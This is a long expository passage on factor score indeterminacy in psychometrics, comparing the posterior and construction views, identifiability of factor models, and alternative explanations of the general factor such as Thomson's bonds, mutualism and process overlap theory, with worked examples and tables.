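Psychologists usually work with test batteries too small to determine anyone's factor score. They agree on the algebra of this indeterminacy but interpret it in two ways. The statistician David Bartholomew defended the posterior view, in which each person has one unknown score on one factor and indeterminacy is ordinary uncertainty about that score. Guttman, Schönemann and Steiger developed the construction view, in which many different variables meet every requirement for being the factor, so "the factor" does not refer to a single variable.

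### Uncertainty about one score

A Bayesian statistician starts with a prior distribution, which expresses what she knows about a quantity before seeing the data, and uses the data to calculate a posterior distribution. For a factor score, the prior is the distribution of the factor in the population, which we can assume is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

Suppose that person A scores .9 on each of the four tests in Example A. The calculation is easiest in terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The prior has a precision of 1, and each test adds λ²/ψ:

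1 + 1.78 + .56 + .33 + .19 = 3.86

The posterior variance is 1/3.86 = .26, so the standard deviation is .51. The posterior mean is the sum of λᵢxᵢ/ψᵢ over the four tests, divided by 3.86, which gives 1.0. This mean and variance are the same as the regression score and its error variance.

If we leave out the 1 that represents the population, we divide by 2.86 and get Bartlett's score, 1.35. It uses only person A's own results, while the regression score, which Thomson introduced, also accounts for the fact that most people are closer to the average than those results suggest.

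In *The origin of factor scores*, Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) trace the posterior view back to Thomson. They draw on the letters he and Bartlett exchanged in the 1930s, most of which survive in Edinburgh, and fill gaps in the original derivations. They judge that Thomson was on the right lines, although the statistics of his day limited what he could express. Bartholomew had made the general argument in the 1980s. According to Peeters, he thought many psychometricians had wrongly treated the factor as an unknown parameter instead of a random variable. In his view, what they called indeterminacy was only their failure to state how uncertain their estimates were.

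### One person's scores on many variables

In the coin example, a person with an estimate of 1.0 who tosses heads scores 1.51 on one version of the factor and .49 on the other, each one standard deviation from the estimate. On the posterior view, these are two equally plausible values of a single score. On the construction view, they are the person's actual scores on two different variables. Since both variables qualify as the factor, there is no further fact about which score is right.

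The same column of numbers can count as a set of guesses about the factor in Bartholomew's view and as a factor in Guttman's. Suppose a statistician draws a random value for every person from that person's posterior distribution. Each value is the person's estimate plus .51 times a standard normal draw, which is exactly Guttman's method for constructing a factor. Bayesian methods that repeatedly fill in the missing factor scores, such as the one Aitkin and Aitkin advocated, therefore generate a new version of the factor each time.

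In about 98 per cent of these columns, person A's score is above zero. On the posterior view, this means person A has a 98 per cent chance of being above average on the factor. On the construction view, it means person A is above average on 98 per cent of the variables made this way.

The agreement, however, depends on the normal distribution. The factor model's requirements for means, variances and correlations barely restrict a single person's score. If 1,000 people took the tests and their scores had exactly the correlations in Example A, one version of the factor would give person A a score of about 17 and another a score of about −15, because the other 999 factor scores could compensate. Nobody would propose either version as a measure of ability, but rejecting them requires an assumption about how ability is distributed that does not follow from the correlations.

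### The exchange of the 1970s

Psychometricians discussed indeterminacy widely around 1930, but the subject received little attention as multiple-factor methods became popular. Schönemann and Wang revived it in 1972. Much of the argument that followed was about Guttman's minimum correlation, which many readers thought had disturbing consequences for the factor model.

McDonald answered in 1974 that a factor is unobservable, and "uniquely defined but numerically indeterminate". In Example A, the minimum correlation of .48 is between two variables treated as if both could be the factor. If there is only one factor, at least one of the two variables is not that factor, so the correlation between them does not show how well the tests measure it. McDonald thought that Guttman's index was inconsistent with the factor model's foundations in probability theory. He saw no cause for alarm in the traditional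 indices, which are based on the correlation between the factor and its estimate.

In 1976 B. F. Green conjectured that a weighted sum of the tests predicts every version of the factor equally well. With one factor, we can see why by writing out the average squared error of any weighted sum w′x, where w is the list of weights and λ the list of loadings:

average of (f − w′x)² = 1 − 2w′λ + w′Σw

A linear estimate of the factor has the same average squared error whichever version of the factor we choose, because all versions have the same variance and the same correlations with the tests. In Example A, this error is .26 for the best estimate and .36 for .8x₁, which uses only the first test. *On the construction of all factors of the model for factor analysis* proves Green's conjecture in general, including for models in which some tests have no unique variance.

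Green's result is reassuring for anyone who only wants to estimate a factor score, since the estimate is equally accurate whichever version is true. But it doesn't make the versions any more alike. In Example A, the average squared difference between two opposite versions is 4 × .26 = 1.04, four times the average squared error of the estimate.

Elffers, Bethlehem and Gill (1978), in *Indeterminacy problems and the interpretation of factor analysis results*, sided with Guttman. They thought a strong theory of the subject matter could partly overcome the indeterminacy of the loadings, the unique variances and the number of factors. But they called the indeterminacy of the factors themselves a major obstacle to interpretation, and recommended measuring it with Guttman's index.

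The choice of index depends on what an analyst wants to know. In Example A, the correlation of .86 between the factor and its estimate measures how accurate the estimate is for every version of the factor. The minimum of .48 is more relevant to two researchers who publish identical loadings and want to know whether they must be talking about the same variable.

In 1976, Schönemann and Steiger proposed avoiding the problem by replacing factors with components. In their regression component analysis, the analyst chooses the weights, defines each component as the weighted sum of the test scores, and then calculates the loadings. With the weights of the regression score in Example A, the loadings on the standardised component are .93, .70, .58 and .46, which have the same proportions as the factor loadings. Like a principal component, this component gives everyone exactly one score but leaves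 the remaining parts of the tests correlated.

### Maraun's criterion

In 1996 the journal *Multivariate Behavioral Research* devoted a special issue to the dispute, in which the other contributors responded to Maraun's article *Metaphor Taken as Math*. Maraun (1996) argued that the dispute depends on the criterion for calling a variable a common factor of a set of tests. In his view, the model's equations provide that criterion. When the model fits, infinitely many variables satisfy the equations, and he considered each one a common factor in the full sense. He argued that anyone who insists on a single hidden factor has imported metaphors and other senses of the word "factor" from outside the model.

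The equation x² = 9 illustrates the logic, since both 3 and −3 satisfy it. It would be odd to say that it has one solution and that we are unsure which. But if x is the side length in metres of a square room with an area of 9 square metres, only 3 is possible. The equation hasn't changed, but we now know that x is a length, and lengths are positive.

Bartholomew and Maraun could agree on every number for person A, because Guttman's theorem, Green's result and the minimum correlation are mathematics, and so is the posterior distribution once we assume that the factor is normal. Whether satisfying the equations is enough to make a variable *the* factor depends on what it takes to name something. The description "the person in this room who is over six feet tall" picks out someone only if exactly one person fits it. The description "the variable with these loadings that leaves what remains of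 the tests uncorrelated" can't pick out one variable, because Guttman proved that many fit it. Adding "and that caused the scores" would leave at most one, but factor analysis can't establish that such a cause exists and fits the model.

In some applications, the researcher can identify the cause independently. Steiger gives the example of electrodes that record the brain's response to sounds. Each electrode may pick up signals from a few sources, mixed with random electrical noise. If physiologists can locate those sources by other means, a factor can refer to the activity of a particular source, and the posterior view is the natural one. A psychologist who infers general ability from test scores alone has no independent way to identify it.

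Johnson connects the problem to the philosopher W. V. Quine's account of underdetermination, in which rival theories imply the same observations and differ only in extra theoretical matter. Two versions of the factor in Example A fit this account exactly, because each reproduces all four test scores for every person and they differ only in what Quine would call "stuffing". Accepting this comparison does not require accepting Maraun's conclusion. Rival theories can fit the same evidence while only one of them is true, and likewise one version of the factor could cause the test scores while the others do not.

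### What Mulaik and Steiger disagreed about

Mulaik and Steiger, who both wrote commentaries for the special issue, had already disagreed about what an analyst discovers by fitting a factor model. According to Steiger, Mulaik defended factor analysis in 1990 by arguing that factors go beyond the tests, so factor analysis can discover latent variables that component analysis cannot. Steiger replied that "discovering a factor pattern is not the same as discovering a factor". The loadings show how the tests depend on the factor, but all the information the test scores contain about the factor itself is in the estimate, which is a component.

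He concluded that analysts should name a factor by looking at the weights used to estimate it from the tests, rather than at the loadings, which they usually use. He compared this to a cook explaining what is in a dish by listing the ingredients and their amounts. In Example A, the loadings are .8, .6, .5 and .4, but the weights are .58, .24, .17 and .12. If the first test were vocabulary and the other three were puzzles, an analyst using the loadings would name the factor as a fairly general ability, while one using the weights would choose a name closer to vocabulary.

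Naming a factor by its recipe is a problem because the recipe changes with the battery. If we add a second test with a loading of .8 to Example A, the first test's weight falls from .58 to .39, while its loading stays at .8. A 2004 encyclopedia entry on factor analysis, citing Mulaik, makes this objection to components in general, saying that for theoretical work they are artefacts of the particular variables the researcher happened to analyse. Steiger's rule accurately describes the score an analyst can calculate, but a psychologist who wants a name that carries over from one battery to the next needs to base it on something else.

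### McDonald's defence of the factor

In his commentary, McDonald partly agreed with Maraun but warned that if indeterminacy were a reason to discard the factor model, psychologists would have to give up nearly all their other methods of measurement. One of these is item response theory, a family of models in which the probability of a correct answer to each question depends on the person's position on an unobserved trait.

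The warning is mathematically correct. Ten questions marked right or wrong have only 1,024 possible answer patterns, so people with the same pattern can differ on the trait. As with factor scores, redrawing everyone's trait value from the posterior distribution gives a second variable that fits equally well. When the questions account for 80 per cent of the trait's variance, the two variables correlate .80.

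But an argument can have unwelcome consequences and still be sound, and Maraun seems to have accepted these. In the chapter titles of his unpublished book *Myths and confusions* (2003), which concern latent variable models in general, he calls it a myth that such a model is a detector, and also a myth that latent variables are unobservable. The last part is about "replacement variate generators", a name that suggests formulas for producing new variables rather than instruments for finding hidden ones.

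McDonald's positive answer was that a latent variable gets its meaning from a behaviour domain, the whole set of behaviours that the tests are supposed to sample. For example, the domain might be the addition of two two-digit numbers. There are 90 such numbers and so 8,100 problems, if 23 + 58 and 58 + 23 count separately. If a child would solve 75 per cent of them, a test of 20 problems might easily give a score of 13 or 17 instead of the expected 15, so the test does not determine the child's standing on the domain. That standing is still uniquely defined, as the percentage of all 8,100 problems that the child would solve. It is therefore uniquely defined but numerically indeterminate, as McDonald had said of factors in 1974.

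Naming the domain in advance also gives a psychologist a reason, other than fit, to choose between the two ways of extending Example A. When the domain is addition problems, this answers Steiger's charge of circularity, because anyone can tell whether a problem belongs without looking at its loading. It is much less clear which tasks belong to general intelligence, or which questions belong to extraversion. McDonald acknowledged that his approach requires researchers to work out their psychological concepts more carefully than they commonly do. Steiger was more pessimistic. He thought that tests added to a battery would almost certainly not fit its existing factors, and that the enlarged battery would have different factors.

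Even a well-specified domain gives the factor only a limited meaning. The child's score on the 8,100 problems describes what the child can do, and a psychologist could define it without believing that a single ability produces the answers. Widening the domain to three-digit numbers would define a different quantity. McDonald's account therefore specifies what a factor score refers to, but it does not show that the factor causes the test scores.

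### Measuring the uncertainty without removing it

The special issue did not settle the dispute. Peeters describes its commentaries as often sharply conflicting, and as the last broad treatment of the subject in psychometrics. In 2026 he judged that Bartholomew was right to ask for a statement of uncertainty, but that the posterior distribution measures the indeterminacy without resolving it. The most plausible scores still lack the variance and correlations that the model requires of a factor, and infinitely many other sets of scores remain possible.

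One of his illustrations overstates the problem. For a factor with a ρ² of .5, he moves everyone's estimate up together, then down together, by 1.96 posterior standard deviations, or about 1.4, so most people score high the first time and low the second. No version of the factor could do this, because the model fixes the average score at zero. The model also makes the errors for different people independent, so they nearly cancel across a large group. His conclusion doesn't depend on this illustration, since the two factors made from a coin also rank people differently and do satisfy the model.

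Bartholomew could reply that he never took the estimate to be the factor, and that if there is one factor, nothing is left to resolve once the analyst has stated the uncertainty. Peeters is right that the posterior variance in Example A is still .26 after the calculation. Whether that variance leaves a problem of meaning as well as accuracy depends on whether the analyst had a particular variable in mind before fitting the model.

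*Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty* (2019) accepts that indeterminacy is uncertainty but treats it as a serious fault. Metrology, the science of measurement in physics and engineering, requires every measurement to come with a statement of uncertainty that covers more than random error. According to the article, psychologists have long known the mathematics of factor indeterminacy but have mostly ignored it. It also argues that indeterminacy threatens the validity of psychological measurement because it blurs the link between a factor and the concept it is meant to represent.

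Suppose a psychologist reports a 95 per cent probability that person A's reasoning ability lies between 0 and 2. The calculation supports this if reasoning ability is any one of the normally distributed versions of the factor, and the psychologist need not know which. If reasoning ability is not among them, because it correlates differently with the four tests, the interval describes some other variable, and the psychologist could not detect the mistake from the posterior distribution.

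## Other causal models that produce the same correlations

Arguments about factor scores assume that the common factor model describes how the test scores arose, but the correlations can't establish this. Even within the factor model, the same correlations can fit different unique variances and different numbers of factors. Psychologists have also proposed other causes that produce the pattern Spearman attributed to g, such as many small elements shared between tests, or abilities that strengthen one another as they develop.

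### Counting equations and unknowns

For p tests, the table Σ supplies p(p + 1)/2 equations, one for each correlation and one for each test's variance. A model with m uncorrelated factors has pm loadings and p unique variances to find. Rotation lets the analyst choose m(m − 1)/2 angles freely, which reduces the number of unknowns by that amount. The equations therefore outnumber the unknowns by

((p − m)² − (p + m))/2

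*Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis* (Anderson and Rubin, 1956) uses this count as a rough guide. If the count is negative, an analyst can expect infinitely many solutions. If it is positive, the model fits only when the correlations satisfy that many conditions, and the solution is then usually unique apart from rotation.

| Tests | Factors | Equations minus unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
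| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 |

With two tests, a one-factor model has two unknown loadings but only one correlation to determine them. If that correlation is .48, the loadings must multiply to .48, so the first can be anywhere from .48 to 1. A third test adds one loading and two correlations, which gives three equations for three unknowns. Anderson and Rubin prove that the correlations determine a one-factor model if and only if at least three of its loadings are nonzero.

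Every factor in a larger model also needs three nonzero loadings, so a positive count does not guarantee that the correlations determine the unique variances. Suppose six tests all load .6 on one factor, and the last two also load .5 on a second. The count is +4. But only the correlation between the last two tests depends on the second factor, and second-factor loadings of .4 and .625 would explain it equally well, since .4 × .625 = .5 × .5. The unique variances of these two tests could therefore be .39 and .39, or .48 and .25.

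With four tests and two factors, the count correctly predicts trouble. Thomson worked through an example with these correlations:

r₁₂ = .4, r₁₃ = .4, r₁₄ = .2, r₂₃ = .7, r₂₄ = .3, r₃₄ = .3

In Thomson's example, two factors can reproduce the correlations among four tests if the first test has a communality of .5 and the fourth .13, but also if the first has .24 and the fourth .20. The first test's communality can be anywhere from .23 to 1. Adding a fifth test that also fitted two factors would fix it at a single value, .70.

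Thomson had built these correlations from three factors. One contributed to tests 1, 2 and 3, another to tests 2, 3 and 4, and the third to tests 1 and 4. An analyst who looked for the smallest number of factors would stop at two and miss the three that generated the data. An analyst could also choose too many factors. Hosszejni and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2022), in *Cover It Up! Bipartite Graphs Uncover Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, cite Reiersøl's 1950 result that if some number of factors fits, infinitely many solutions with more factors fit too.

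Six tests and three factors are a borderline case, because the number of equations minus the number of unknowns is exactly zero. Thomson, citing a 1939 paper by Wilson and Jane Worcester, warned that two different sets of communalities may then fit. Anderson and Rubin cite Wilson and Worcester for an example with only one solution. Both can be true, since the number of solutions can vary between correlation tables.

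For larger batteries, *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) cites a 1997 proof by Bekker and ten Berge that the unique variances are almost surely fixed whenever the count is positive. The proof assumes that no loading is fixed at zero. For models with zeros, Hosszejni and Frühwirth-Schnatter give a rule that an analyst can check from the pattern of zeros alone. Each factor must enter at least three tests, every two factors must enter at least five between them, every three at least seven, and so on. If the pattern meets this rule, the correlations fix the unique variances for nearly all values of the nonzero loadings.

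The hierarchical solution of Example B fails this check because it has only six tests for three factors. *Unidentified Bi-factor model* (2021), a technical note on models of this form, confirms that they have no unique solution, although they have three more equations than unknowns. General loadings of .57 for all six tests therefore fit as well as general loadings of .73 for the verbal tests and .45 for the spatial tests. Adding a third kind of test to Example B would determine the general loadings, just as a third test determines the loadings on a single factor.

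### Thomson's bonds

Thomson thought the correlations might not come from a few common factors. According to Tredoux's (2025) critical history of the idea, he began in 1916 with dice experiments meant to show that overlapping group factors could produce Spearman's hierarchy. In his mature sampling theory, the mind has a vast number of small elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on only some of them. A bond could be inherited or learned, and he left its physical nature open.

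In the simplest version, a test score is the sum of the bonds that the test uses, and people differ independently on each bond, with a variance of 1. If there are N bonds and test i uses a proportion pᵢ of them, its score has a variance of pᵢN. The covariance of two tests equals the number of bonds they share. If each test's bonds are a random selection, tests i and j will share about pᵢpⱼN, so their correlation is

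r = pᵢpⱼN/√(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

Suppose there are 10,000 bonds and the tests in Example A use .64, .36, .25 and .16 of them. The first two tests use 6,400 and 3,600 bonds and share about 2,304, so their correlation is 2,304/√(6,400 × 3,600) = .48. This and the other five correlations match those in Example A, yet all four tests share only about 92 bonds, fewer than 1 per cent of the total.

The proportions are the communalities of the one-factor model, but the two models divide the variance differently. In the factor model, 65 per cent of the total variance of the four tests is unique to individual tests. In the bonds model, bonds used by only one test account for about 25 per cent. Thomson considered the smaller share an advantage, because he thought large unique parts were a serious drawback of having few common factors.

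With only a few bonds, the overlaps between tests vary a good deal by chance. Thomson imagined a mind with six bonds and four tests that used five, four, three and two of them. Over all possible selections, the tetrad differences averaged exactly zero, with a standard deviation of .20. When he doubled the number of bonds, the standard deviation fell to .13. The variance is roughly proportional to 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of bonds, so with 10,000 bonds the standard deviation would be about .004.

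Thomson concluded that a hierarchy of correlations shows how little structure the mind has. If tests can draw on any combination of bonds, chance alone makes the tetrad differences close to zero. This exasperated Spearman, who complained in his 1930 autobiography that earlier critics had denied that the hierarchy occurred, and now Thomson was saying that it could hardly fail to occur (quoted in Deary, Lawn and Bartholomew, 2008, *A conversation between Charles Spearman, Godfrey Thomson, and Edward L. Thorndike*).

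Spearman also objected that a high correlation would require each test to use nearly the whole mind. Two tests that use equal proportions of the bonds would each have to use 75 per cent of them to correlate .75. Thomson answered that similar tests may draw on the same sub-pool of bonds, such as a verbal one, and so share many bonds without using most of the mind.

Any theory that does without g needs something like these sub-pools, because the tests in large batteries form groups as well as sharing a general factor. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* reports an analysis that Carroll helped carry out in 2003 of 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. It produced one large general factor and nine narrower ones.

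### Whether bonds are pieces of g

Tredoux argues that Thomson only restated Spearman's theory. The proportion pᵢ is the square of a test's loading on g, so √(pᵢpⱼ) is the product of the two tests' loadings. In his view, a bond that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, and Thomson replaced one g with "a gaggle of little gs". He adds that chance has no real explanatory role in the theory, because the expected correlation depends only on how many bonds each test needs.

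A short calculation supports the first part of this objection. The sum of all a person's bonds, including those that no test in the battery uses, correlates √pᵢ with test i, which gives .8, .6, .5 and .4 in Example A. This sum also accounts for every correlation among the tests, so it satisfies all the equations that define the common factor. Thomson came close to saying this when he described g as an index of the span of the whole mind.

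But the total is not a common cause of the scores. In Example A, 36 per cent of the bonds play no part in the first test. Strengthening one of these would raise the total without changing the score on the first test. A bond is general only in the sense that some test could use it.

Tredoux also understates the role of chance. Two tests that use .64 and .36 of the bonds could share none of them, or the second could use only bonds that the first also uses, so their correlation could be anything from 0 to .75. It is .48 only if the selections are unrelated, as they are under random sampling.

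His complaint about the mechanism is harder to answer. Many problems require steps in a particular order, so a mind cannot solve them just by adding up independent contributions. Thomson never explained how a test calls up its bonds or how their work combines. Tredoux reports that the psychologist Arthur Jensen thought the theory too vague to falsify directly, and that Eysenck considered it unlikely given reaction-time data. A reaction-time test that correlated .30 with the first test in Example A would have to use about 14 per cent of all bonds, which is a large share for a task as simple as pressing a button when a light comes on. A defender could reply that some bonds are basic properties of nerve cells that every task needs, but such freedom in deciding what counts as a bond makes the theory hard to test, as Jensen objected.

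In a second 2009 paper, Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn defended Thomson by arguing that his bonds model is a viable alternative to Spearman's on both statistical and biological grounds, and that no statistical analysis of the test scores can distinguish the two models. Deary and Lawn published another paper on the subject in 2025 with two new co-authors, and the journal's editors invited Tredoux's commentary in response.

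### Two classes of people

The same correlations can arise if people fall into distinct classes. Suppose half the population belongs to a high-ability class and half to a low-ability class. The average scores on the four tests of Example A are .8, .6, .5 and .4 in the high-ability class and −.8, −.6, −.5 and −.4 in the low-ability class. Within each class, the tests are uncorrelated.

The first two tests then correlate .8 × .6 = .48, because both averages are positive in one class and negative in the other. The other correlations in the table follow in the same way. Statisticians call this a latent class model because the classes are not observed. It fits Example A as well as a continuous factor does, even though people in the same class do not differ on the variable that explains the correlations. Similarly, three classes can produce the same correlations as two factors, because the averages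 of three groups can differ in two independent directions.

The full distribution of scores can distinguish these models even though the correlations can't. If scores are normal within each class, scores on the first test form two peaks, because the class averages are 1.6 apart and the standard deviation within each class is only .6. Rescaling the test to a normal distribution would remove the peaks, but the models would still differ in how the average score on the second test changes with scores on the first. About 99 per cent of people who score 1 on the original scale of the first test belong to the upper class, so above that score the average on the second test rises almost no further. If the factor and the unique parts are normally distributed, that average keeps rising by .48 for every standard deviation on the first test.

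### Abilities that help one another

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they support one another's growth. A child with a good vocabulary can follow explanations of arithmetic more easily, for example, and a child who reasons well can work out the meaning of new words. The authors called this mutualism, a term that biologists use for species that benefit each other, and adapted an equation from ecology:

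dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is its rate of growth. The first term describes an ability developing on its own. It grows at a rate set by aᵢ and levels off at a limit, Kᵢ, which depends on the person's genes and environment. The second term adds the help it gets from every other ability j, with Mᵢⱼ giving the strength of that help. Growth stops when

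xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability therefore ends above its own limit by an amount that depends on the others. Suppose four abilities have uncorrelated, equally variable limits, and each receives help of strength .1 from each of the other three. Their final levels then all correlate .27 with one another. A one-factor model fits these correlations perfectly, with loadings of .52, although no general ability helped produce them.

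Unequal influences between abilities can reproduce the correlations in Example A. Let the first ability help the second, third and fourth with strengths of .48, .33 and .24. Let the second help the third and fourth with strengths of .14 and .10, and the third help the fourth with a strength of .07. If the limits are uncorrelated and have variances of 1, .77, .82 and .88, the final levels have the same correlations as in Example A, apart from rounding. For example, the correlation between the first and third abilities is .33 + (.14 × .48) = .40. Help goes in only one direction here to keep the arithmetic simple, but in other solutions abilities help each other in both directions.

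Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, in defending Thomson, said it was unclear whether mutualism had any advantage over a revived bonds model. But mutualism does include a claim that Thomson's theory does not, namely that the level of one ability affects how fast another grows.

### Overlapping processes and bottlenecks

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they explain the correlations by supposing that different tests use some of the same elements, but they describe these elements in much more detail. A vocabulary test uses verbal processes, and a puzzle with shapes uses spatial ones. Both tests also use executive processes, which control attention and keep information in mind during a task. The overlap is not random, because executive processes enter far more tests than the others do.

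The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the elements combine. In the simplest bonds model, a strong bond can make up for a weak one. Kovacs and Conway allow this among processes of the same kind, but multiply the chances of success across different kinds. If a person has a .4 chance of meeting a problem's executive demands and a .9 chance of meeting its verbal demands, the chance of a correct answer is .4 × .9 = .36. Perfect verbal ability would raise it only to .40, because the executive processes act as a bottleneck.

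This explains why tests of reasoning and working memory usually load highly on g. It also predicts that tests will correlate more strongly among people of low ability, since weak executive processes would limit all their scores. The ordinary factor model, which assumes the same loadings for everyone, does not predict this.

Kovacs and Conway regard g as a summary of the overlap, not a cause of it. Their theory requires several executive processes, with different tests using different combinations of them. If all tests shared one executive process, it would be a general cause much like the one Spearman proposed.

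### Evidence beyond one table of correlations

Models that produce the same correlations can predict different effects of changing a person's abilities. The table gives the effect of several such changes on each test in Example A, in standard deviations. The last two rows use the version of mutualism in which the positive effects between abilities all go one way.

| Model and change | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
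|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common factor: raise the factor by 1 | .80 | .60 | .50 | .40 |
| Common factor: raise only the unique part of test 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two classes: move a person to the upper class | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.00 | .80 |
| Bonds: strengthen all the bonds that test 4 uses | .32 | .24 | .20 | 1 |
| Mutualism: raise the limit of ability 4 by 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mutualism: raise the limit of ability 1 by 1 | 1 | .48 | .40 | .32 |

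Training experiments come closest to making such changes. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined 145 comparisons from studies of working-memory training. People improved on tasks like those they had practised, but when the control group also did an activity, there was no convincing evidence of gains in nonverbal reasoning, reading or arithmetic. This is awkward for process overlap theory, in which better executive processes should help on many tests. A defender of the theory has to say that people learned ways of doing the practised tasks without improving their executive processes.

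The result is less of a problem for mutualism than it appears. In the example where each of four abilities helps the others with strength .1, training that raised one ability by .3 standard deviations would eventually raise each of the others by only about .04. An experiment would need roughly 10,000 people per group to have a good chance of detecting this effect, and enough time for the other abilities to grow. The correlation of .27 is much larger because it combines influences among all four abilities in both directions.

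Schooling is a longer and stronger intervention. A 2015 study by Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and a set of cognitive tests at about 70. People with more education did better at 70 than their scores at 11 predicted. In the best-fitting model, education acted directly on some of the tests and not through g. Several scores can therefore rise together without general ability rising, as the bonds and mutualism models allow. A factor theorist can accept this too, because g need not be all that affects test scores.

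Mutualism's most distinctive prediction is that, during development, being better at one ability helps others grow. In 2017, Rogier Kievit and colleagues studied vocabulary and reasoning in 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than one in which a single general factor drove both. But the study was observational, so something it did not measure, such as school quality, could have contributed to both the early scores and the later gains.

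Another developmental finding counts against mutualism. If abilities begin uncorrelated and become linked as they grow, the general factor should get stronger during childhood. Gilles Gignac tested this in 2014 with data from published test batteries, and found that the general factor stayed about equally strong from early childhood to old age. Mutualism could still be right if most of the linking happens before children are old enough to take the tests, but the prediction would then be much harder to check. Thomson expected the general factor to weaken as children grow up. He cited reports that it takes more factors to describe adults' scores than children's, and suggested that education and work gradually impose a structure on the mind.

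In 2021, Javier de la Fuente and colleagues used genetic data to estimate how far the same DNA differences influence seven cognitive tests. One genetic factor accounted for 58 per cent of the genetic variance on average, although the figure for individual tests ranged from 9 to 95 per cent. A single cause could explain this result, but the rival models can also produce genetic correlations. In the mutualism example, if genes alone determined the four limits, and different genes determined each one, the final abilities would still have genetic correlations of .27.

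The effects of individual DNA variants provide a better test. A variant that influenced the tests of Example A only through a common factor would have to affect them in the proportions 8 : 6 : 5 : 4. A variant that affected a few bonds, or the limit of one ability, would generally produce a different pattern. De la Fuente and colleagues separated variants with broad effects from variants linked to particular tests, and found both kinds. We would expect broad effects if there were a common factor, but a variant could also have them by altering many bonds or several executive processes.

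Brain studies have not found a single area that could be the general cause. In 2010, Jan Gläscher and colleagues compared brain injuries with test scores in 241 patients. Lower scores on g were associated with damage to particular areas of the frontal and parietal lobes and to the connections between them. This network fits process overlap theory, since its areas are active in many tasks that require attention and working memory. It is also compatible with a single general ability that depends on several areas working together. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to show that damage to different parts of the network impairs different executive processes, and that each impairment lowers scores on a different set of tests.

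## Whether different test batteries yield the same general factor

If g exists independently of the tests used to measure it, different sets of tests should yield the same g. The psychologist John Horn doubted that they would, calling general factors hodgepodges of distinct abilities that would change with the contents of the battery. Other psychologists have tested this by giving the same people several batteries, extracting a general factor from each and correlating the results. When the batteries are broad, the correlations are usually above .9 and often close to 1. The meaning of these correlations depends on whether the researchers compared loadings, estimated scores or the factors in a fitted model.

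### Loadings, estimated scores and modelled factors

To compare loadings, a researcher can put the same tests into two batteries and correlate their general loadings in one battery with those in the other. A high correlation means that the tests with higher loadings in one battery also have higher loadings in the other, but it does not show whether the loadings are similar in size. In Example A, the factor loadings of .8, .6, .5 and .4 correlate .97 with the loadings on the first component, although the component accounts for 50 per cent of the variance and the factor for only 35 per cent.

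Many researchers use the congruence coefficient instead, which compares two columns of loadings, λ and μ, without first subtracting their averages:

Σλᵢμᵢ / √(Σλᵢ² × Σμᵢ²)

The congruence coefficient is high whenever all the loadings are positive. If a second analysis of Example A gave the same loadings in reverse order, .4, .5, .6 and .8, the congruence would be .88, which is fair similarity by a common rule of thumb. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of loadings would be −.94.

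Researchers can also estimate each person's score on both factors and correlate the estimates. If both estimates come from the same tests, they will agree almost automatically. The statistician Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that two weighted sums of the same positively correlated tests correlate more and more closely as the number of tests grows, provided that all the weights are positive. Even with only the four tests in Example A, if we reverse the weights of the regression score so that the weakest test counts most, the new score still correlates .80 with the old one.

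When the estimates come from separate batteries, their errors lower the correlation between them. Suppose two batteries each have four tests with loadings of .6, and both measure exactly the same factor. Each estimate has a ρ² of .69, and the two estimates correlate only .69.

A structural equation model removes the effect of these errors by estimating the correlation between the factors. If the factors of the two batteries correlate φ, a test with loading λᵢ in the first battery and a test with loading λⱼ in the second should correlate λᵢφλⱼ. If every loading is .6, tests in the same battery correlate .36. If tests from different batteries also correlate .36, φ is .36/.36 = 1, and if they correlate .27, φ is .27/.36 = .75. Spearman's 1904 correction similarly divides the correlation between two sets of measures by a figure based on the correlations within each set.

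### How far loadings depend on the battery and the method

In 1987 Robert Thorndike analysed 65 tests that the US Army Air Forces had used to classify aircrew. He divided 48 of them into six batteries of eight and inserted each of the other 17 into every battery in turn, which gave each of the 17 tests six loadings on the general factor. *The dependability of general-factor loadings* (Floyd, Shands and colleagues, 2009) reports that the loadings from different batteries had a median correlation of .85, with a range from .52 to .94. On average, a test's six loadings had a standard deviation of .07, so a test with an average loading of .60 would typically have loadings between about .53 and .67.

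In 1994, Arthur Jensen and Li-Jen Weng applied up to ten kinds of factor analysis to artificial correlation tables whose true general loadings they knew, and to a real table of 24 tests. For the real tests, the rank correlations between the loadings from different methods averaged .91 and ranged from .79 to 1. In 1991, Malcolm Ree and James Earles had compared the scores estimated by 14 methods and found correlations of .93 to .999 between them. As they acknowledged, Wilks's theorem predicts such high correlations between scores made from the same tests, so the result is weak evidence that the methods had found the same factor.

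Floyd and colleagues varied the battery, its size and the method together. They used tests from the Woodcock–Johnson III, a large American battery, with data from 1,409 people aged 20 to 39. They used seven tests the way Thorndike used his 17. The table gives the range of loadings on the general factor for four of the seven, first with one factor extracted from each of five separate batteries, then with those batteries cut to two tests.

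| Inserted test | Batteries of 7 or 8 tests | Batteries of 2 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Concept formation | .69 to .73 | .62 to .78 |
| Spatial relations | .53 to .57 | .47 to .84 |
| Verbal comprehension | .79 to .93 | .53 to .94 |
| Visual matching | .45 to .70 | .43 to .81 |

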